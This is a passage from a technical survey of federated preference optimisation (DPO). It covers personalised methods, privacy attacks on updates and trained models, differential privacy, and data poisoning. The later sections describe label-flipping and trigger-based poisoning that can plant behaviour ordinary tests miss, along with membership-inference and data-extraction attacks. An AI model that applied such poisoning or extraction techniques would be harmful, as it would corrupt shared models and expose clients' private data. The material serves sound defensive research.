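Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in a preliminary experiment with 11 clients and pairs of secure and insecure code. DPO's average preference accuracy was 87.18% when the clients' data came from the same distribution and 80.27% when their distributions differed. The table gives each client's accuracy, rounded to a whole number.

| Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
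|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution (%) | 86 | 89 | 87 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 80 | 83 | 78 | 94 |
| Different distributions (%) | 82 | 88 | 75 | 65 | 83 | 80 | 83 | 60 | 89 | 88 | 90 |

Average accuracy fell by 6.9 points when clients had different distributions, but the worst-served client's accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, and the gap between the best and worst clients grew from 16 points to 30. Two clients did better in this setting. The clients' data changed between the two settings, so some of these differences may reflect easier or harder test pairs.

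This experiment barely tests disagreement between clients, because secure code is the preferred response however the pairs are divided. A client with Python code and a client with C code, for example, would have different prompts but would both prefer secure code. The loss more likely comes from drift, from too few examples of some kinds of code, or from the difficulty of fitting them all with one small model.

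Other federated tests leave the same gap. Jiang and colleagues gave three clients mostly dialogue pairs and two clients mostly Reddit pairs, and write that this creates the conditions for opposed gradients. But these clients differed in the source of their data, and none had another's labels reversed. Jiang gave each client a separate slice of one dataset and varied the local steps, participation and delays, but did not vary how much the clients differed.

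A direct test would give two groups of clients the same pairs of responses and reverse the preference labels for one group. Repeating the test on pooled data would show how much harm comes from the conflicting labels and how much federated training adds. A control in which clients had different prompts but judged responses by the same standard would measure the effect of topics alone.

The nearest evidence comes from reward models trained on pooled data, rather than from federated DPO. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which annotators labelled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of the prompts, compared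 with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the first (68.2% against 72.6%).

The two sets of labels also cover different prompts, so this doesn't test conflict alone either. It does show that clients with the same values could conflict because one asked its annotators for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. A federation can avoid this by agreeing on labelling instructions before the first round. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and the spread of those scores revealed the mixed criteria without any record of which instruction an annotator had followed. With one version of the method, ranking responses by the low end of the range cut failures on jailbreak prompts to 13.4%. FedDPO has no such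 range because it gives each response a single implicit reward.

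## Can clients train together and still keep their own preferences?

A federation can give each client its own policy. In personalised federated learning, clients share part of what they learn and keep the rest local.

Suppose 75% of the hospital's labels favour the brief answer, A, and 75% of the clinic's favour the detailed one, B. The ideal margin of A over B is then 1.10 for the hospital and −1.10 for the clinic. If the two clients count equally, a shared policy settles at 0, which suits neither. Let each client's margin instead be u + v, where u is shared and v is private. With u = 0, private values of 1.10 and −1.10 give both clients their ideal margins. With u = 1, private values of 0.10 and −2.10 give the same margins. The preference pairs therefore don't determine how to divide the margin between u and v. The split depends on which parameters the clients share and how they train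 them.

### A shared adapter with private heads

FedPDPO, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in March 2026, shares the LoRA adapter and keeps three other parts private. The first is the output head, the model's last layer, which turns the internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The second is a bottleneck adapter just before the head, which in DistilGPT2 compresses the internal state from 768 numbers to 256, expands it again and adds the result to the original state. The third is a reward head, a small network that averages the internal states over a response and outputs one score. Each client trains about 39 million parameters, nearly all of them in the output head, and uploads only the LoRA adapter's 0.3 million.

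The reward head changes the DPO loss. For each pair, Zhu and colleagues calculate a combined margin,

Δ = Δ_implicit + w × s × Δ_explicit,

and the loss is −log σ(βΔ). Δ_implicit is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so without the second term this would be ordinary DPO. Δ_explicit is the difference between the reward head's two scores. The factor s is the average size of Δ_implicit in the batch divided by the average size of Δ_explicit, which puts the two on the same scale. The weight w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over the rounds.

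For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, Δ_implicit is 5. If the reward head scores the responses 0.8 and 0.3, Δ_explicit is 0.5. If the batch averages are 4 and 0.4, s is 10, and with w = 1 the combined margin is 5 + 5 = 10. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.378 to 0.269, so the policy learns less from a pair that the reward head already ranks correctly.

In each round, a client first freezes the shared adapter and trains its private parts. It then freezes the private parts, trains the adapter and uploads it. Zhu and colleagues alternate the two steps so that what the private parts have learned can influence the shared adapter.

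The table shows preference accuracy on IMDB film reviews with ten clients. FedRep, the strongest of the other methods in this test, keeps only the output head private.

| Method | Private parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | None | 76.45% |
| FedRep with DPO | Output head | 80.43% |
| FedPDPO without reward head | Output head, bottleneck adapter | 81.94% |
| FedPDPO without bottleneck adapter | Output head, reward head | 82.44% |
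| FedPDPO | All three | 85.23% |

FedPDPO beat FedRep by 4.8 percentage points, but by only 1.5 points without its reward head. Much of its advantage therefore comes from restoring an explicit reward, the component that DPO was designed to remove. The reward head has only about 0.2 million parameters, and each client trains it together with the policy instead of in a separate stage.

It is less clear why the reward head helps. The test ranks responses by the policy's log-probabilities, so the reward head's scores don't count towards the result. Zhu and colleagues prove that adding a correction to a Bradley-Terry margin leaves a valid Bradley-Terry model, but this doesn't show that the correction improves the policy. The reward head may help by training the bottleneck adapter, which the output head also uses. Part of FedPDPO's lead may also come from other differences in training. Its clients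 made an extra pass over their data in each round to train the private parts, and Zhu and colleagues list a FedPDPO-specific setting that can exclude up to half of the samples.

The IMDB clients differed in how hard their pairs were, but all of them preferred the positive continuation. In the test with three different datasets, FedPDPO averaged 73.4%, compared with 68.3% for FedDPO and 70.6% for the best personalised alternative. The results show that keeping parts of the model private to each client helps a small model fit varied data. However, these clients differed in topic rather than in values, so the test doesn't show how well FedPDPO copes with clients who would label the same pair in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues also claim an advantage over isolated training, but their main comparison doesn't include clients that trained alone.

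### A shared model with private adapters

Jiang and Sarkar's pFedDPO (October 2026) reverses this division, so clients share the whole base model and keep their LoRA adapters private. Each client loads the latest base model, adds its own adapter, trains both together for a few steps and uploads only the change in the base model. Jiang and Sarkar argue that averaging adapters would dilute individual preferences, since an update that suits one client may harm another.

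In this design, a client uploads as much as it would if FedDPO trained the full model. For the 7-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues used, that is about 1,600 times as much as an adapter. Clients also can't get the reference policy by switching off the adapter, because the base model changes every round. Freezing the base model and giving each client two adapters, one shared and one private, would make uploads smaller. Jiang and Sarkar cite work on dual adapters in ordinary federated fine-tuning, and the same idea should carry over to DPO.

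Their main theoretical result changes Jiang's convergence bound, which contains κ², a measure of how much clients' gradients differ. They assume that each client has the best adapter for the current base model, and use κ_eff² to measure the differences that remain. The term for differences between clients becomes 16M²η²τκ_eff², the other three terms stay the same, and the new bound adds a fifth term, Cε.

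The new term arises because real adapters get only a few training steps per round, so they are not quite optimal. ε is an upper bound on the average squared size of their remaining gradients, and C is a constant.

For example, with only a shared margin, the hospital's and clinic's gradients always lie 0.25 on either side of their average, so κ² is 0.0625. If each client also has a private value and sets it optimally, both gradients for the shared value are zero, so κ_eff² is zero.

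A real adapter can't absorb every difference between clients. Jiang and Sarkar show that, to a first approximation, κ_eff² is smaller than κ² if the clients' adapters change the weight matrices in the same few directions and these changes have little effect on the gradient in other directions. They acknowledge that independently trained adapters don't generally meet the first condition. Their adapters also cover only some of the attention matrices, so differences that affect other parameters remain at any adapter rank.

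Even a smaller κ_eff² doesn't guarantee a lower bound. The saving must exceed the new term:

16M²η²τ(κ² − κ_eff²) > Cε.

The left side shrinks with the square of the learning rate, but the right side has no such factor, so at a low enough learning rate the personalised bound is worse than the original unless the adapters are very close to their best values. The proof also reuses the steps behind Jiang's original bound, so it needs the same correction.

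Jiang and Sarkar tested pFedDPO on DistilGPT2 with five clients, each holding 120 pairs from Reddit. After 80 rounds, pFedDPO had a smaller gradient than full-model FedDPO but similar loss and preference accuracy. Accuracy on the training pairs averaged about 80% and ranged from 75% to 85% across clients. A private adapter can easily memorise those pairs, so accuracy on them is not evidence of useful personalisation.

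They also report that the measured differences between clients' gradients fell by 85–90% during training. They acknowledge that some of this fall reflects ordinary learning, and they show no corresponding curve for FedDPO. Another reason not to rely on gradients as a measure of success is that rank 4 gave both the highest accuracy and the largest final gradient of the four adapter ranks they tried.

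### Grouping clients

Another option is to group clients with similar preferences and train one model for each group. FedBiscuit, the method with several selectors, groups clients this way, but its selectors then vote on the labels for a single policy. In the doctoral dissertation *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) tested whether such groups help when each client wants its own model.

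Kim trained selectors, which predict the preferred response, rather than DPO policies. One test used 34 real annotators as clients, who had compared an average of about 4,250 pairs of Reddit post summaries each. The other used 40 simulated clients in four equal groups with conflicting tastes. Some preferred elementary explanations and others PhD-level ones, and some preferred humorous responses and others serious ones. Kim trained either one model for everyone or several models for groups, and each client then used its own pairs to fine-tune the model it received.

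For the real annotators, the single model was better than the grouped models before and after fine-tuning. For the simulated clients, its accuracy before fine-tuning was only about 50% overall and below 40% in two of the groups. The grouped models started higher, and with four models the method correctly recovered the four groups. But after about ten fine-tuning steps on batches of 16 pairs, the single model was more accurate than the grouped models in every group. It also overtook models trained on the correct groups, which Kim had fixed in advance.

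The amount of data behind each model probably explains much of this. Five clients took part in each round, so with four groups each model received updates from only one or two clients on average. The single model learned from all the clients, and the few things they disagreed on were quick to relearn. The number of groups also doubles with each independent question of taste, so two questions produce four groups and ten would produce 1,024, even though clients in different groups might agree about almost everything else.

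Kim's single federated model was also a better starting point than a model trained on the pooled data. The two were about equally good when clients took one local step per round, as expected, because averaging after one step is close to taking a step on pooled data. The federated model's advantage grew as local steps increased to 30. Kim suggests this is because pooled batches mix contradictory labels, while each federated client adapts to a consistent set before averaging. Client drift, usually a problem when training a shared model, may therefore do less harm, or even help, if every client fine-tunes afterwards.

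Given these results, FedDPO followed by local fine-tuning is the obvious first method to try and the baseline that more complicated methods should beat. But a DPO policy may take longer to adapt than a selector. To reverse a 75% preference, a selector must change its log-odds by 2.2, while a DPO policy with β = 0.1 must change the log-odds between the two responses by 22.

Kim's simulated clients also had 1,200 training pairs each, and the real annotators averaged even more. In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) consider clients with only 20 pairs. Their method, APO, trains an aligner, a model that adjusts a language model's responses to suit a user. Each client states how much weight it gives to objectives such as helpfulness and safety, and training uses a separate DPO loss for each objective.

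APO groups clients by the objective that most needs improvement, which depends on both their weights and their losses. Suppose a client gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and the initial losses are 0.6 and 0.9. The weighted losses are 0.48 and 0.18, so helpfulness needs the most improvement, even though its unweighted loss is lower. Clients whose objectives rank in the same order by weighted loss go into one group. APO then splits the groups further according to how each client's losses would have to change to match its weights. Within a group, clients train a shared starting model. They then repeatedly adapt it with a few examples, and the server uses the results to make the starting model easier to adapt.

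With Llama-3.2-3B, APO raised the average score from 0.76 with FedAvg to 0.83 on Chatbot Arena data, and from 0.74 to 0.79 on UltraFeedback. A reward model graded the responses, and the scores accounted for each client's weights. In a preliminary test with 15 clients, starting from a shared model also did better than training alone on 20 examples. A measure of how well the models covered the trade-offs between objectives rose from 0.728 to 0.820.

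It is unclear how much of this gain comes from grouping, because APO also adds the practice in adapting. Replacing its groups with groups based on stated weights lowered the average score only from 0.72 to 0.70. (The 0.79 above corresponds to the best scores in this comparison, not the averages.) APO also needs more information than FedDPO, since clients must know their weights and have separate feedback on each objective, neither of which an ordinary preference pair contains.

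### One model that adapts to each client's preferences

A model can also take a description of the client's preferences as an input. Clients then share all the main parameters, but each has its own vector, a short list of numbers that represents that client. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, FedVPA-GP.

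Like FedBis, it first trains a selector across clients and then trains the policy on the server. For each pair, the client's copy of the selector subtracts the model's internal state for the rejected response from its state for the chosen one. A small encoder network turns the difference into a probability distribution over vectors of 32 numbers, and the selector's prediction depends on a vector drawn from this distribution. On the server, the policy receives the client's vector along with the prompt, generates new responses and learns by DPO from the selector's choices between them.

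Methods that learn a distribution in this way, called variational methods, normally add a penalty that keeps each client's distribution close to a standard one. When a client has few pairs, the penalty can dominate, and all clients end up with nearly the same vector. To prevent this, Koo and colleagues replace the standard distribution with a mixture of other clients' distributions, and each client learns which of the others to give more weight. The server also sorts clients into equal-sized clusters by their average vectors, and an extra loss pulls the clusters apart. The additional traffic is only 256 bytes per client per round.

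Their test is closer to a real conflict of values than the tests used for FedPDPO and pFedDPO. Half the clients held only helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, and the other half held only harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of a frozen baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Model | Clients | Helpful: FedDPO | Helpful: FedVPA-GP | Harmless: FedDPO | Harmless: FedVPA-GP |
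|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 10 | 48.12 | 66.45 | 77.34 | 89.21 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 50 | 43.05 | 58.32 | 69.22 | 84.05 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 100 | 41.48 | 55.18 | 67.15 | 82.31 |
| Gemma-2B | 10 | 52.34 | 73.21 | 83.12 | 96.34 |
| Gemma-2B | 50 | 44.15 | 64.48 | 78.45 | 95.12 |
| Gemma-2B | 100 | 41.22 | 60.15 | 75.33 | 92.45 |

FedVPA-GP won more often on both measures in every setting, usually by a wide margin. FedBiscuit also trains on the policy's own responses but scored about the same as FedDPO, so training on those responses doesn't explain the difference. A simpler variational method, without the two remedies, achieved much of the gain (66.82% and 89.15% with Gemma-2B and ten clients).

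Koo and colleagues also tested ten clients that had not taken part in training. The system calculated a vector for each client from its local pairs, without changing any parameters. Win rates were 63.16% for helpfulness and 91.23% for harmlessness, only two or three points below those of the participating clients. This is an advantage over private heads and adapters, which a new client would have to train. FedVPA-GP also kept its advantage over a shared standard when one group was small. When only two of ten clients held harmlessness pairs, it won 87.23% of harmlessness comparisons, against 70.24% for FedBiscuit.

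However, the selector's formula, as printed, cannot represent two clients with opposite preferences. It adds an amount to the scores of options A and B that depends on the client's vector but not on the two responses. Suppose one client prefers response s to response t, another prefers t to s, and the selector is given each pair in both orders. Option A's lead over option B must then be larger with s first for the first client, and with t first for the second. But a client's vector changes the lead by the same amount in both orders, so which order gives the larger lead depends only on the base scores, which both clients share.

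During training, the encoder calculates the vector from the chosen and rejected responses, so the vector may also reveal the label that the selector is supposed to predict. The code may differ from the formula, or the gains may have another cause. The results are promising enough to replicate, but a federation should not rely on them until someone has.

### Harmful preferences and a shared floor

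Personalisation protects a client's unusual preferences, including harmful ones. In FedDPO, the shared model learns to refuse harmful requests if most of the relevant pairs favour refusal, even if one client wants it to comply. With a private head or adapter, that client can make its own version of the model comply again.

A client that collects only helpfulness pairs benefits from other clients' harmlessness pairs in a shared model, and may lose that benefit in a personalised one even if it has no bad intent. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels failed on jailbreak prompts about twice as often as one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

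The win rates in the table don't show whether this happened with FedVPA-GP. The table has one figure for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but none for how harmless the responses to helpfulness clients were. A model that answers each group differently could do well on both measures and still be unsafe for half its users. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation might reinforce users' harmful biases, and call for safety guardrails.

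A natural safeguard is a common set of safety preferences that every client's model must respect. None of the methods above includes one. APO comes closest, because in its Chatbot Arena test every client must give safety some weight, but that weight can be close to zero.

The simplest floor would be a public set of safety pairs that each client mixes with its own, though its strength would depend on the proportions. Suppose a client has 100 pairs that favour complying with some kind of harmful request, and the public set has 300 that favour refusing. Refusal then has 75% of the relevant pairs, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing by about 59,000. If the client has 900 such pairs, the odds shift equally far towards complying. It would be safer to give the public pairs a fixed share of the weight, say 75%, however many pairs the client has. DPO's tendency to amplify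 majorities, which harms minorities in a shared model, would then strengthen the floor.

A client that trains its own private part of the model could still leave out the common pairs. The server could not detect this by testing the shared model, because the finished model exists only on the client's machine. Enforcement is easier with a conditioned model such as FedVPA-GP, as long as the policy stays on the server. The server can then train on the common pairs with every client's vector and test the model's refusals with each vector before release.

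The clients would also have to agree on what the floor contains. A security company may need explanations of malicious code that a school would want the model to refuse. A narrow floor would be easier to agree on, but it would leave more harmful preferences in place.

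## Does federated DPO protect clients' data, and can one client corrupt the model?

Federated DPO keeps preference pairs on the client's machine, but the adapter the client uploads and the averaged model every participant receives can both reveal something about them. The server never sees the labels, so it can't check whether a client has falsified them.

### What an update reveals

In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees a client's update searches for the text that produced it. The attacker guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's update. The server is well placed to do this because it knows the model the client started from.

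*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) traces these attacks from images to text, where the search is harder because words can't change by small amounts. One attack, LAMP, alternates between numerical adjustments and changes to the words. Another, FILM, infers words from the gradient of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. FedDPO clients freeze that layer, so FILM would not have the gradient it needs. Most attacks of this kind target clients that train every parameter, but that paper and *MineGrad* (2026) describe attacks on adapters. LAMP and FILM come from work on classifying or predicting text, so they are evidence about supervised training, not DPO.

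The label, meaning which response the annotator preferred, may be easier to recover from a DPO update. For a single pair, let v be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the dispreferred one. The DPO gradient is −β × σ(−h) × v. If the annotator had made the opposite choice, it would be β × σ(h) × v. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that the line v lies along depends on the texts and the model but not on the choice. Someone who already knows the prompt and both responses can therefore calculate that line and infer the label from the gradient's direction. A FedDPO client that takes ten steps on batches of 32 combines the gradients of 320 pairs in its update, which makes single labels harder to recover but does not guarantee their privacy.

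### What the trained model reveals

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference pairs. Its score for a pair is

π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) − π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

A training pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 scores e² − e⁻³, or about 7.3. An unseen pair with log-ratios of +0.2 and −0.1 scores e^0.2 − e^−0.1, or about 0.3. The attacker needs either the reference policy, which every FedDPO client has, or a related model. The attack still worked on a 7-billion-parameter model when the reference was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

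The table gives the probability that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Stack Exchange: DPO | Stack Exchange: PPO | IMDB: DPO | IMDB: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA-7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, the attack recognised DPO's training pairs very reliably. On IMDB, where the model only has to prefer positive film reviews, it did little better than guessing against the larger models. Feng and colleagues explain that these models learn the rule almost at once, so they don't need to memorise examples. Their theory also predicts more leakage from smaller datasets, which would put a federation of small clinics at greater risk.

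The attack barely worked on PPO, which trains the policy on its own responses rather than the stored ones. On Stack Exchange, PPO also achieved a higher average reward than DPO with Mistral-7B. Leaving out the reward model may therefore reduce privacy in a federation. But the attack targeted only policies. A reward model learns directly from the preference pairs, so sharing one among clients could leak those pairs in another way.

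Jiang, Xiao and colleagues measured how well an attacker could guess which response an annotator had preferred. They calculated the attacker's advantage by subtracting the accuracy of a model that had never seen the labels, and then any improvement that also appeared on unseen pairs. After one pass over the data, ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets. This baseline included instruction tuning on the preferred responses, which may account for part of the advantage.

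Attackers can sometimes recover whole texts. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce data from instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and that a base model trained on the recovered texts achieved a meaningful share of the original model's performance. These findings don't establish how much text attackers can recover from a model trained with DPO.

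### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. In the simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients contribute 0.105 and 0.015 to the average of one adapter weight. With a shared random number of 7.3, they send 7.405 and −7.285. Neither value alone reveals the client's contribution, but they sum to 0.12. Practical protocols also handle clients that drop out before the random numbers cancel.

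Jiang and colleagues claim in their position paper that combining secure aggregation with preference training would need new protocols for contrastive losses. This seems wrong, because secure aggregation only adds up lists of numbers, and a DPO-trained adapter is such a list. The choice of averaging method matters more. Secure aggregation works if the server averages the clients' B and A matrices separately, or if the clients train them alternately. To average the products BA, the server would need clients to send them at full size, because secure aggregation hides each client's small matrices.

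Secure aggregation leaves the average visible, and in a small federation the average can reveal a lot about each client's update. Only two clients took part in each round of the original FedDPO experiments. If the client that contributed 0.105 knows both clients' weights in the average, it can subtract its own weighted share from 0.12 and recover the other client's update exactly. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent attacks on the finished model, because the model is the same with or without it.

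### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what others see. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

where δ is a very small number. The parameter ε is called the privacy budget. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain pair was in the data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise this to at most 62% if ε is 0.5 and 73% if ε is 1. If ε is 16, the odds can rise by a factor of nearly 9 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although real attacks may do much worse than the limit allows.

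The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold C, shortening it to length C, then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Each further use of the same data uses up more of the privacy budget, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up.

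The differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one preference pair, an ε of 1 guarantees little protection for a client with 3,000 pairs, because together they can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e³⁰⁰⁰. Protecting a whole client requires clipping its entire update and adding enough noise to hide whether it took part.

Client-level protection in a small federation needs a lot of noise relative to the clients' updates. For a single noisy release with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a common formula, C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8C on every parameter. If five clients' updates, each of length at most C, all point the same way, they add up to at most 5C, which is about as much as the noise, while a thousand clients could contribute 1,000C. Client-level protection therefore suits large federations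 of individuals. A few hospitals would do better to protect each patient or annotator, which requires enough noise to hide one person's pairs among everyone else's.

### Does noise harm DPO more than other training?

Jiang and colleagues argue in the position paper that the DPO gradient carries less signal relative to noise than an ordinary supervised gradient, because it is the difference between two log-probability gradients. They expect the noise to outweigh the signal particularly early in training, when the model does not yet distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

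The argument has a gap, because DP-SGD clips and adds noise to the difference between the two terms, not to each term separately. If the terms largely cancel, the clipping threshold can be lowered, which reduces the noise in proportion. The timing is also doubtful, because a pair's weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair, while the noise stays the same size. The noise should therefore do more harm later in training.

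Clipping may also do harm by removing DPO's weighting, which reduces a pair's influence as the model learns it. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary to keep the model from degenerating. Suppose a pair's gradient has length 5 at a weight of 0.5, and length 3.8 once the model has partly learned the pair and the weight has fallen to 0.378. With a threshold of 1, both gradients are clipped to length 1, so the pair has the same influence as before.

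Jiang and colleagues also conjecture that the number of pairs each client needs grows in proportion to

d / (ε² × Δ²),

where d is the number of adapter parameters and Δ is the smallest margin, in absolute value, among the client's pairs. Halving ε would then require four times as many pairs. But every margin is zero when training starts, so the formula as written demands infinite data at that point.

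Their experiment doesn't settle the matter. They trained the 16-million-parameter network with ε from 0.5 to 5, and the share of test pairs with a positive margin went up and down instead of rising with ε. They attribute this to chance, which is reasonable with 60 test pairs. They did not compare against supervised training. They also set the noise with the formula for a single release, although each client sent updates for 50 rounds, so the true ε for the whole run was higher than the stated one.

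Larger experiments used pooled data. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF using DPO with DP-SGD, and also tested methods that protect only the label. The table shows the share of test pairs with a positive margin.

| Method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | – | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD | The whole pair | 16 | 55% |
| Random label flips | The label | 1 | 60.3% |
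| PrivDPO | The label | 1 | 63.6% |
| Random label flips | The label | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| PrivDPO | The label | 0.5 | 59.4% |

The model trained with DP-SGD learned very little, even with its loose privacy budget. Its loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 without differential privacy, and changing the clipping threshold gave no clear improvement. Training also took six times as long.

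LoRA might help considerably here. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so going from 3 billion parameters to FedDPO's 4.2 million would shorten it by a factor of about 27. Storing a separate gradient for each pair would also take megabytes instead of gigabytes. It is unclear whether this would restore the accuracy, because using a smaller adapter also changes the signal.

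*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results. A reward model gave LLaMA-8B's responses an average score of 1.49 after private DPO with ε = 1 and 1.88 with ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy. These figures deserve little weight. The score was higher at ε = 0 (1.60) than at ε = 1, even though training at ε = 0 can learn nothing from the data. By the paper's own formula, ε = 3 requires noise on every parameter about seven times as large as the length of the entire clipped gradient, so it is hard to believe that the model did as well as with ordinary training. The printed DPO loss also omits the reference policy.

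The DP-SGD result shows that noise can harm DPO severely. But none of these experiments compared private DPO with private supervised training on the same data, so the claim that noise harms DPO more than supervised training is untested.

### Hiding only the choice

PrivDPO, proposed by Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, does much better because it hides only which response the annotator chose. It assumes that the attacker already knows the prompt and both responses. Flipping labels at random can also hide the choice, with each label having a 73% chance of staying correct at ε = 1, but the flips bias training towards smaller margins. PrivDPO instead multiplies each pair's loss by a random factor that averages 1. Some pairs push the model the wrong way, but the expected gradient is unchanged. At ε = 0.5, the attacker's advantage in guessing training labels fell below 1 percentage point on all three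 datasets.

PrivDPO changes only the loss, so a client could apply it on its own machine and not have to trust the server to add noise. The guarantee covers one label used once, so a client that goes through its pairs three times at ε = 1 has a total ε of 3. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's labels together to future work. Because PrivDPO leaves the prompt unprotected, it suits volunteers who compare summaries of public Reddit posts but not clinicians whose prompts describe patients.

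### Private feedback on synthetic text

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents POPri, a method that uses DPO on the server to train a large model to write text resembling the clients' private text. No training takes place on the clients' machines.

In each round, the server's model, LLaMA-3-8B, writes ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts. The server sends clients a numerical summary of every sample, and each client scores every sample by its average similarity to the client's own texts. The client then clips its vector of 18,000 scores to a length of at most 1 and adds noise. Secure aggregation combines the vectors so that the server sees only the total, which means each client can add just a small share of the noise that the whole group needs. For each prompt, the server takes the highest-scoring sample as the preferred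 response and the fifth-highest as the dispreferred one, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO. The model would learn less from a pair with a lower-scoring dispreferred sample, but if the two scores were closer, the noise might reverse their order. After the last round, the model writes a synthetic dataset, and the server uses it to train a small model for the clients.

Hou and colleagues tested the small model on predicting the next token of biology abstracts, treating each abstract as a client. With client-level protection at ε = 1, its accuracy was 68.6% with POPri, compared with 66.3% for an earlier synthetic-data method and 61.8% for the better of two methods for private federated training. Accuracy was 60.6% with no private data and 72.2% with no privacy protection, so POPri closed about two thirds of the gap between them. The paper's abstract, as published at ICML 2025, ranks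 the methods in the same order but gives a lower best figure for POPri, 58% of the gap, against 28% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 3% for private federated training.

POPri tolerates noise better partly because each client uploads 18,000 numbers rather than the small model's 82 million parameters. But its "preferences" measure how similar samples are to the clients' text, not which response a client judges better. Aligning a model with clients' values this way would require each client to judge thousands of samples, probably with its own reward model. Hou and colleagues also warn that clients must score the samples even if none is relevant. A client whose texts are all in Spanish might have to choose between English samples, and so reinforce a model that is useless to it.

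### Poisoned preferences

A client that reverses its labels trains the model towards answers that other clients reject. As with honest disagreement, when β is small the model strongly favours the answer preferred in most of the relevant pairs, so such a client is most dangerous on narrow subjects that few other clients cover.

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested attacks of this kind on preference data and found that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. Some attacks work only when a particular trigger appears in the user's query, so ordinary tests may miss them. IPO was the most resistant of the preference losses compared on HH-RLHF. A plausible reason is that all the pairs containing a trigger have consistent preference labels, so DPO can keep widening their margins, while IPO pushes the margins only to a fixed target.

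*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can only reverse labels. It shows that the attacker can often produce the same learned reward with fewer reversed labels than earlier attacks used. It also cites experiments in which existing defences gave limited protection. The frequently cited result that poisoning 0.5% of the data can significantly alter a model comes from instruction tuning.

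All of this concerns poisoned datasets held in one place. A malicious client in a federation can also overstate how many pairs it has or upload an adapter that no preference data would produce. But averaging dilutes its update, and honest clients' training in later rounds works against it. Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark in which 10% of clients are malicious and only the honest clients' results count, but their own experiments had no malicious clients. The damage one client can do to FedDPO still needs to be measured.

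### Robust aggregation

The server can replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates, such as the median. Suppose five clients change one adapter weight by 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and −2. If all clients count equally, the average change is about −0.37, so one client has reversed the direction of the update. The median change is still 0.04. The coordinate-wise median method takes the median separately for each parameter.

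Krum chooses one client's entire update. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the smallest total. With five clients and at most one attacker, it uses the two nearest. In the example, Krum would choose one of the two changes of 0.04. It discards what the other four clients learned in that round, which is wasteful when their data differ.

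Both rules assume that honest clients send similar updates. If the fifth client had sent −0.04 because its staff sincerely prefer a different kind of answer, the average would be 0.024, but the median would still be 0.04, ignoring an honest minority. Jiang and colleagues compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Their preference pairs and updates could look the same. An attacker is harder to detect when honest clients differ more from one another.

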